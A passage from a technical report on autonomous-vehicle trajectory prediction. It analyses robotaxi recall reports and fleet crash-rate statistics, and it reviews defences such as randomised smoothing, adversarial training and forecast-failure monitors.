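The injuries also affect when a car should brake for an unlikely collision ahead. In the earlier example, a missed collision was 99 times as bad as a needless stop, which gave a threshold of 1%. If a motorcycle close behind makes the needless stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. A fixed threshold would make the car brake too readily with a motorcycle close behind or not readily enough on an empty road.

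Zoox mentions no connection between its braking fix and the driveway fault, though their dates are close. It released the fix to its test vehicles on 30 July 2024, and the software with the fault was on the road from 1 August. Reducing needless braking can, in principle, cause more missed collisions. But Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), on an unrelated detection fault, gives the same 1 August starting date, so the date may only reflect how Zoox numbers or groups its software releases.

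### Type of error and warning time

| Case | Forecast | Actual motion | Type of error | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Pedestrian stays still or follows the next lane | Crosses into the SUV's lane | False negative | Detected 5.6 s before impact, forecast in the SUV's path 1.2 s before |
| Cruise, June 2022 | Oncoming car turns right | Drives straight on | False negative for stopping, probably a false positive for driving on | Not stated |
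| Cruise, March 2023 | Bus keeps moving | Slows down | False negative | A few seconds at most between the bus's front disappearing and the bus slowing |
| Waymo, December 2023 | Not stated | Pickup stays partly in the lane | Apparently a false negative | Not stated; the pickup was at a constant angle |
| Zoox, April 2024 (San Francisco) | Collision with a motorcycle from behind | Motorcycle hits the vehicle after it brakes | False positive, according to Zoox | Not stated |
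| Zoox, April 2025 | Car enters the lane | Stops | False negative for the path chosen | Not stated; too short above 64 km/h |

Only the Uber investigation includes a timeline in seconds. Without one, readers cannot work out when a correct forecast would still have prevented the crash, or how many forecasts in a row were wrong. Even a short table of times, speeds and forecast paths in each recall report would make the other cases much more useful.

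Better forecasts were possible in the Uber, bus and pickup cases because the relevant motion was already visible. In the two cases where a driver might have done either of two things, predicting the choice perfectly may have been impossible, and the realistic improvement is a better estimate of each option's probability.

### Recalls for other faults

Not every recall of a driving system involves prediction. In May 2025, after the Las Vegas crash, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. Because of a detection fault, the robotaxi started to move without continuing to detect the rider, though it did not touch them. In December 2025, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) described 62 needless lane-line crossings, none of which led to a collision. One of several causes was that the software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles. Such a label implies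 something about whether a vehicle will move, so classification and prediction partly overlap, but Zoox does not name a wrong forecast.

A recall by the robotaxi company Avride is easier to mistake for a prediction failure. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the company on 6 May 2026 over 21 incidents. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes vehicles that changed lanes or veered sideways without yielding to traffic in the next lane. It gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which sounds much like Zoox's confident prediction, but the confidence here concerns the vehicle's own manoeuvre. The behaviour could come from a wrong forecast of the other car, a failure to detect it, or a planner that accepts too small a gap.

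Avride's remedy mostly restricts the vehicle's own sideways movements and blocks lane changes when the software identifies a conflict. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it wrote of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. NHTSA's summary, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), also describes only the driving behaviour, so counting these incidents as forecasting errors would be a guess.

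Other recalls in 2026 concerned road hazards rather than the future paths of road users. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) stems from an incident in which a vehicle drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire. In November, Sinkewicz (2026) reported two more Waymo recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

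When one network forecasts other road users' movements and also generates the vehicle's own path, as in Waymo's current design, engineers may find it harder to attribute a crash to the forecast in particular. Recall reports may therefore name prediction less often even if prediction errors still cause as many crashes.

### Companies as witnesses to their own crashes

The companies that wrote the recall reports also built the software, held the data and had an interest in how the public saw the crash. Their admissions of error are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own predictor. Their claims that a situation was exceptional, or that another driver was to blame, should be treated with more caution.

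Zoox (2025) reported to California's motor vehicle department that on 4 April 2025 in San Francisco, a cyclist on an electric bike veered left into the path of one of its vehicles at an intersection. The company wrote that the vehicle "appropriately braked hard" and that contact was unavoidable. This may be true, but an outsider would need the forecasts from the seconds before the crash to judge whether the vehicle could have slowed down earlier.

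Even the NTSB depended partly on Uber, which supplied the data and had a representative in the group that examined the automation. However, the investigators could question the company, request a playback of the sensor data and reach their own conclusions. NHTSA also influenced which faults became recalls. Cruise in 2022 and Zoox in March 2025 both wrote that they filed their recalls in deference to the agency's position, so a crash with a similar cause might not have led to a recall if the agency had taken less interest.

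The evidence that the fixes work comes mainly from the companies' own tests. Cruise released an update within two days of the bus collision and concluded that it would prevent a recurrence, but gave no figures on whether the new software braked needlessly more often. Uber reported that removing its braking delay had not increased false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h). The SUV in Tempe had approached the pedestrian at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

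A recent case unrelated to prediction shows why such assurances need checking. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a query on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, according to an entry in the online registry The Machine Record. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

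Six cases are also far too few to estimate how common each type of error is, and they include only forecasts that led to a crash and then to a public explanation. These documents omit cases where a forecast missed a collision but the next forecast corrected the error or another driver prevented the crash by braking. Crash rates for whole fleets cover more events but rarely show which part of the software failed.

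Nobody in these cases appears to have tried to fool the software. That is only weak evidence about the risk of deliberate attacks, because the cases are few and a company might not recognise an attack. The cases are more informative about how to test for accidents. A search that alters only a car's acceleration and steering can produce a driver who creeps forward and stops, as in the driveway crash, but not a bus whose front section disappears from view, a pickup that travels at an angle to its tow truck, or a pedestrian whom the software repeatedly classifies as something else. To find such failures, a test also has to vary the shape, visibility and classification of road users in the data that the predictor receives from the perception stage.

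## What crash rates of deployed fleets can show

Recall reports describe single crashes, while a crash rate measures how often a fleet crashes over all the miles it drives. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and independent researchers also found a large reduction.

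Crash rates of deployed fleets are good evidence about total harm so far on the streets where those fleets drive. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are still too rare to compare, and about forecasting faults in unusual situations, which may add almost nothing to the average crash rate.

### Which crashes and which miles count

A crash rate is the number of crashes x divided by the distance driven m, and the comparison with human drivers is a ratio of two such rates:

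$$\lambda=\frac{x}{m},\qquad \text{reduction}=1-\frac{\lambda_{\text{fleet}}}{\lambda_{\text{human}}}$$

The two rates are hard to compare. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included any physical contact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would report such a bump to the police. Waymo's comparison therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

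NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

A fleet's crash rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the rate it is compared with also has to count vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. The US rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

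Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. It weights the human rate by where in each city its cars drive, since dense areas have more crashes, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records would not list that car either. So if a robotaxi brakes because it wrongly predicted a collision, and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison omits that crash.

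### Waymo's record and an outside check

These are Waymo's rates per million miles through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Even at the low end of a 95% interval, the reduction is about 85%.

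Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-only crash data to human benchmarks at 7.1 million miles* (2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. The 0.41 figure was based on only three crashes and is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2, so the rise to 0.67 since then is not evidence that safety has declined.

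The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers do not report. Of the 736 incidents that were real crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, only 22% met this standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

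That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Deciding which crashes were reportable is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. But the federal data record police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and only 16% of those they rejected, so their judgement was reasonably good.

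The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but 47% below theirs. The 47% figure understates the difference, because Waymo's count includes injuries nobody would have reported to the police, but the estimated reduction still depends heavily on the benchmark.

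Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. The empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries, since airbags deploy in empty cars too and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by just as much.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of the newest cars.

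Average human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a car that beats the average may still be less safe than an attentive driver. Critics have therefore proposed stricter comparisons. A report by the New York group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and the New York drivers had 2.15. But the report concluded that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone.

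The data do not support that conclusion, because the intervals for the two crash rates overlap. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles, for an interval of 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles, and the New York drivers had 16 in 1.75 billion, for an interval of 0.005 to 0.015. The New York rate is also less than a twentieth of Waymo's benchmark for ordinary drivers in the cities where it operates. Professional skill alone can hardly explain a gap that large, so the definitions or records probably differ too.

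### Fleets without published mileage

No federal rule requires companies to publish how far their driverless cars travel. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise but could not calculate a crash rate. They judged that the company's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

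For Tesla, journalists have estimated crash rates from company statements. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* counts 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or 17.5 per million. The cars crashed at this rate even with safety monitors on board, which Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* describes. But the 17.5 isn't comparable to a human rate from police records, because a raw count of federal reports also gives Waymo about 10 crashes per million miles, eight times the IIHS figure. Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't sort the crashes as the IIHS did.

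*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than the miles driven. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service, but a crash rate can't be calculated from that count without the mileage.

### What a record without crashes can show

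In July 2026, Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported. Suppose the true probability of a crash is p per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

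$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 380,000 miles, the bound is 7.9 crashes per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06, and a fleet that crashed at that rate would have a 21% chance of having no crashes over this distance. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with driving better than people or considerably worse, and the record also depends on which incidents Tesla considers notable.

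In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this reasoning to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show how safe they are compared with US human drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
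| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With λ₀ as the human rate and λ₁ as the fleet's true rate, the formula is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The distance needed to show an improvement falls quickly as the improvement grows. If automated cars cause half as many deaths, 1.1 billion miles are enough. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, similarly told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on deaths.

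Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles. City Journal reports two fatal crashes in the first 220 million, neither of which killed anyone inside the robotaxi. At the human rate in the IIHS data, we would expect about five fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet with that same rate would have two or fewer 14% of the time. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

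### One crash in 123,560 left turns

Cruise described its June 2022 crash as the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). That is about 8.1 crashes per million turns, but the true rate could be very different because this estimate rests on a single crash.

The 95% interval contains every expected number of crashes μ for which the observed single crash would not be too surprising. At the lower end, one or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. At the upper end, one or none would:

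$$1-e^{-\mu_{\text{low}}}=0.025,\qquad e^{-\mu_{\text{high}}}(1+\mu_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

The solutions are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing them by 123,560 turns gives about 0.2 and 45 crashes per million turns. A fleet making a million such turns a year could therefore average anywhere from one crash every five years to nearly one a week.

Even this wide interval may be too low for the faulty software. The recalled release had made these turns for only about three weeks, from 13 May 2022 until the crash, and the company doesn't say how many of the 123,560 turns were made by earlier releases. If the faulty release had made 20,000 of them, the interval would run from 1.3 to 279 per million turns.

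In most of those turns, no oncoming car was speeding through a right-turn lane. If one turn in 10,000 involved such a car, Cruise's fleet had encountered that situation about 12 times and crashed once. The risk per turn was low mainly because that situation was rare.

### Why a good average can contain a repeatable fault

The same applies to a whole fleet. If f is how often a situation s occurs per million miles and c is the probability that the car crashes in it, the fleet's rate is

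$$\lambda=\sum_{s} f_s\,c_s$$

Suppose a car meets a certain kind of towed vehicle once in 20 million miles, and misjudges it and crashes half the time. This would add 0.025 crashes per million miles, or 2% of Waymo's rate in the IIHS study. The chance of no such crash in that study's 50 million miles would be 29%.

Cars that run the same software share its faults, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. In Phoenix, for example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. The usual confidence intervals for crash rates assume that crashes are independent, so they are too narrow when one fault causes several crashes. If the fleet grows tenfold, the fault will cause ten times as many crashes without changing the average rate.

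Engineers may know about a serious weakness before it appears in crash statistics. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction zones. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), federal records showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

Crash rates also don't identify causes. An autonomous car may hit another vehicle at an intersection because it failed to detect the vehicle, forecast its path wrongly or braked too late, or because the other driver ran a red light. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) at least separates crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path from other turning crashes, but it compares the mix of crash types, not the rate of each type per mile.

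### How far past miles apply to new software

Waymo's averages combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports a total of 170.7 million miles through December 2025, which suggests that at least a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. But miles driven with an old release are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two drive alike. Cruise's bus crash resulted from a fault in one release, which no amount of driving with earlier releases could have revealed.

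A pooled average also changes slowly. Suppose a new Waymo release doubled the injury rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After 10 million miles, the overall average would rise only to 0.69. Those miles alone would include about 13 injury crashes instead of the expected 7, and chance would produce that many only 2% of the time. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about three weeks, so separate figures for each major release could quickly reveal a large deterioration, though not a new fault that occurs once in 20 million miles.

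*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) lists changing software, the role of remote operators and new cities with different conditions among the reasons why past performance doesn't prove future safety. Waymo's current cities have hardly any snow, for instance, so its record provides no evidence about winter driving.

### What fleet data measure that prediction scores don't

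Fleet data record actual injuries, and they require no assumptions about how a simulated driver behaves or whether a car could follow an altered path. They include situations that nobody thought to test. They also measure the complete system, in which a later forecast, the brakes or another driver may correct for a wrong forecast.

Crash rates limit how much harm missed collisions can have caused. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is one such crash per 11 million miles. Even if wrong forecasts caused all 15, missed collisions of this kind injured people no more often than that on average. The predictor may miss far more collisions that hurt no one.

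Needless braking should increase the number of cars that run into a robotaxi from behind. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo car was hit from behind, 40% fewer per mile than for human drivers, although the 95% interval extends from 65% fewer to 3% more. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. The smaller reduction in being hit from behind could reflect some needless braking, but it could also reflect how little control a robotaxi has over an inattentive driver behind it.

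## Trials of defences and of warnings that a forecast is unreliable

Engineers can try to make a predictor harder to mislead, or they can have the vehicle detect at run time that a forecast is failing and drive more cautiously. In optimisation experiments, averaging over noisy inputs and training on altered drives reduced forecasting errors by between a few per cent and 90%. In one trial, a warning system caught 92% of the harmful failures, but about 70% of its alarms were false.

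Hardly any of these trials counted missed collisions. This is a serious gap, because the first sign of a real collision may be a movement of 10 or 20 centimetres, and a predictor that has learned to ignore small changes in a car's past movement may ignore it too.

### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input

A computed perturbation depends on precise values, so random noise may disrupt it. Randomised smoothing, a defence from image recognition, uses this. The system makes N copies of the target vehicle's past X, adds different random noise ε to each copy, runs the predictor f on all of them and averages the results:

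$$g(X)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Schumann and colleagues used 20 copies and noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 metre. They added the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering. When it is added to the acceleration and steering, a σ of 0.25 metres means random accelerations of about 1 m/s², given 12 past positions a tenth of a second apart. They also added noise to the inputs of some networks during training.

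The largest improvement came on the German roundabout recordings, where small drivable changes had caused very large errors in Trajectron++. The table gives the model's average displacement error in metres.

| Smoothing | Recorded drives | Altered by up to 25 cm | Altered by up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| 25 cm position noise, in testing only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
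| 25 cm control noise, in testing only | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| 1 m control noise, in testing only | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.088 |
| 25 cm position noise, in training and testing | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 |
| 25 cm control noise, in training and testing | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |

The version in the last row cut the error on drives altered within the 25-centimetre limit by 90%, but more than tripled the error on ordinary drives. Judged by average error alone, it is worth using only if more than about 5% of drives are altered in this way. Too much noise made the error worse, at 10.604 metres.

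The gains were smaller on the left-turn recordings. Under the same limit, the best setting lowered Trajectron++'s error from 0.663 to 0.637 metres and ADAPT's from 1.867 to 1.494 metres. On the roundabouts, a little control noise lowered ADAPT's error even on unaltered drives, from 0.537 to 0.494 metres. The best setting depends on the predictor and the traffic, so an engineer would have to tune it for each system.

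A fair test has to compute new perturbations against the smoothed predictor, since a search that accounts for the averaging may find perturbations that still work. Schumann and colleagues don't state whether they did this, and some of their numbers suggest that they did not. With 1 metre of position noise, ADAPT's error on the left turns was 6.576 metres on the recorded drives but only 5.716 metres under the largest perturbations. A search that starts from the recorded drive and is designed to raise the error should rarely lower it. Either the perturbations came from the unsmoothed network, or the noise made the gradients too unreliable for the search to work. In both cases, a search could cause larger errors than those in the table.

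If the perturbations did come from the original network, the 0.487 metres may also partly reflect the perturbations not transferring to the retrained network, rather than the effect of training with noise. Retraining once without noise and repeating the test would show how much of the improvement comes from retraining alone.

Averaging also lowers the error score by itself, because the average of several forecasts is never further from the truth than the forecasts are on average:

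$$\Big\lVert\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i-y\Big\rVert\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\hat y_i-y\rVert$$

Smoothing can remove collisions from a forecast. Suppose that 2% of the forecast futures show a waiting car pulling out by 1.4 metres and the rest show it standing still. As the formula is written, each smoothed future is the average of 20 separate draws. For the smoothed car to reach an ego vehicle 0.9 metres away, at least 13 of the 20 draws would have to show it pulling out. This practically never happens, so the smoothed forecast contains no collision, although the original gave it a probability of 2%. Keeping all the futures from the 20 copies instead of averaging them would avoid this.

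### Training on altered drives

Adversarial training shows the predictor altered drives while it is still learning. In each training step, a search looks for the change δ to the past that most increases the error, and the training program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that error:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

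In its simplest form, training on adversarially altered drives makes the predictor worse at ordinary driving. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, added three remedies. They removed the network's random draws during the search for harmful alterations, because these make the gradients that guide it less reliable. They trained on altered and unaltered drives together and penalised the network if its internal representations of the two differed much. They also enlarged the training data with artificial drives that a real car could perform.

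A search that could move each past position by up to half a metre raised AgentFormer's error on nuScenes, measured as the ADE of the best of five futures, from 1.86 to 5.09 metres. The full method reduced the error under such a search to 2.73 metres, and raised the error on unaltered drives only to 1.91. Simple adversarial training gave 3.81 metres under the search and 2.52 on unaltered drives. An older defence, which smooths the past trajectory before the predictor receives it, gave 4.43 and 2.40. Cao and colleagues argue that such filters protect even less against a search designed to get around them.

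The researchers also connected the predictor to a planner and altered another vehicle's motion over several consecutive forecasts. There were 10 collisions with the ordinary predictor and none with the adversarially trained one. This trial comes closest to a direct test of missed collisions, though the researchers searched for alterations that would cause large errors, not ones that would conceal a collision.

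Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, required one part of the network's internal description to represent whether the car was going straight, left or right, and another part to represent its time gap to the car ahead. A false forecast of a turn then counts as a separate error, in addition to the displacement in metres.

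They report 32% to 73% smaller errors under attack on three datasets, although their results table also includes a 26% reduction, from 3.93 to 2.90 metres on ApolloScape. Error on unaltered drives rose more than in the earlier study, by 5% on ApolloScape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2.

The protection also depended partly on the attack used in training. Attacks that push the forecast forwards caused an error along the road of 3.78 metres without adversarial training, 2.52 metres after training against sideways attacks, and 1.30 metres after training against forward attacks. Neither study trained against concealed collisions, so the protection in that case is unknown.

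Both methods train the predictor to forecast the recorded future from an altered past. Jiao and colleagues justify this by saying the changes are small, but their limit was 1 metre. A waiting car that sets off at 2 m/s² covers half a metre in 0.7 seconds and a full metre in one second. In the simulated left turn, the ego vehicle had to brake within about half a second. A predictor trained to ignore shifts of this size might still predict that the car will stay put when it is already too late to brake. The training data also contain cars that really set off, so the network may learn to distinguish these from altered pasts. Neither study measured whether the training delayed detection of a car setting off.

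Few new defences have appeared since. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a review from April 2025, names these two approaches and one based on causal inference, and notes that many studies still assume full access to the predictor.

### Training a network on its own mistakes

Closed-loop training makes a network forecast from positions that its own errors led to, which never happens when it trains only on recordings. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) had a network forecast six seconds of driving, moved the simulated car along the first two seconds of the forecast, and had the network forecast again from the car's new position. They scored each new forecast against the human driver's recorded path, so the network learned to steer back towards that path.

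The network in this study forecasts the ego vehicle's own path, so it is closer to a planner than to a predictor of other road users. The table shows the share of simulated drives with a collision, first with ordinary training and then with closed-loop training.

| Dataset | One forecast for 6 s | New forecast every 2 s | New forecast every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.97% → 2.96% | 2.49% → 2.38% | 3.95% → 3.08% |
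| DeepScenario | 2.23% → 1.90% | 1.75% → 1.33% | 4.46% → 2.92% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.64% → 1.69% | 1.98% → 1.87% | 2.84% → 2.35% |

At the highest replanning rate, closed-loop training cut collisions by 22%, 35% and 17%. Even after this training, the car still crashed more often with a new forecast every half second than with one every two seconds. In the AdvDO experiment, replanning had prevented crashes, probably because that planner used each update to avoid other vehicles. Here the network mainly continued its own path, so small errors could add up.

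On nuScenes, the collision rates from the two kinds of training differed only after the first 1.5 seconds. The benefit therefore comes from avoiding slow drift, not from reacting to a car that suddenly pulls out.

If the training program can also adjust an earlier forecast to make the next one easier, the network does best at the replanning rate used in training. When Yadav and colleagues blocked this adjustment, the network also worked well at higher rates.

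The surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths and did not react. A companion paper, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026), reports that training with simulated traffic meant to respond to the ego vehicle reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% on DeepScenario. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, however, training with reactive traffic brought no clear benefit, and the simulated vehicles, which were given their recorded destinations, largely repeated their recorded paths. The 79.5% figure is therefore weak evidence for reactive traffic until someone replicates it.

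### Alarms based on recent forecasting errors

A driving system can check its forecasts a moment later, when it observes where the other vehicles have gone. One large error means little, but a run of them suggests that the predictor doesn't suit the current traffic. The standard method for detecting such a run is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_t=\max\Big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\Big)$$

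Here e_t is the latest error, f(e_t) is how likely such an error is in familiar traffic, and g(e_t) is how likely it is in unfamiliar traffic. The sum grows when errors are more likely in unfamiliar traffic than in familiar traffic, and shrinks when they are less likely. The system raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

A single error threshold for raising alarms works badly because normal errors vary so much. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors fall into a low and a high group. The high group made up 6% of errors for one predictor on highways and 42% for another in dense city traffic. A threshold strict enough for the highway would give constant alarms in the city. The paper's monitor estimates which group the latest error belongs to and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

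*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a newer version that also uses the order in which errors occur. It compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs that are normal for the predictor. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, it also gives false alarms in 24% of familiar cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic, compared with 36%, 43% and 51% for the earlier version. The newer method gives clearly fewer false alarms, but still too many for a car to brake hard at each alarm.

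These alarms also come too late for a single dangerous manoeuvre. The ADE of a three-second forecast can be calculated only after three seconds, and the newer monitor then collects several errors before it compares them. In the left turn, the whole event lasts about 1.5 seconds. The method is better suited to lasting conditions, such as Guo and Su's example of a snow-covered intersection, where the car could drive more slowly for the rest of the trip.

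A search that alters a vehicle's motion leaves traces that a system can look for directly. The acceleration test by Zhang and colleagues checked for such traces but raised many false alarms. It would also not help with an ordinary driver who pulls out without looking.

### Alarms only for errors that matter to the plan

Many forecasting errors are harmless. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) therefore monitor the planner's cost, a number that is higher when the plan brings the vehicle too close to others.

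The planner already computes this cost for each of the M forecast futures. Once the real outcome is observed, the monitor computes its cost and ranks it among the forecast costs. If the real cost is higher than nearly all of them, the monitor raises an alarm. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond because it reuses the planner's results.

Farid and colleagues tested several monitors on 260 simulated scenarios with 2,568 forecasts by Trajectron++. They marked about 90 harmful failures by hand. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

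| Alarm is based on | False alarms among harmless forecasts | Harmful failures missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with forecast costs | 8.4% | 7.9% | 72% |
| Time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% | 85% |
| Worst thing the other driver could do | 23.7% | 7.2% | 88% |
| How unlikely the forecast made the real path | 45.9% | 24.5% | 94% |

The cost monitor caught about 83 of the 90 failures and gave about 208 false alarms. Failures are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in this test. If one forecast in 10,000 fails harmfully, the same monitor would give about 900 false alarms for every correct one. Farid and colleagues chose each threshold on the test data, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

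The monitor comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a limited one. Suppose it gives an alarm when reality is worse than all 100 forecast futures, and a "failure" means a cost in the worst 5% of what the predictor expected. The false-alarm rate is then at most

$$(1-0.05)^{100}\approx 0.6\%$$

but the bound on missed failures is 99.4%, because the two bounds always add up to one. The guarantee also concerns what the predictor finds surprising, which may differ from what is dangerous. When Farid and colleagues chose the settings to keep missed failures below 5%, the monitor missed 13.9% of those that people had marked.

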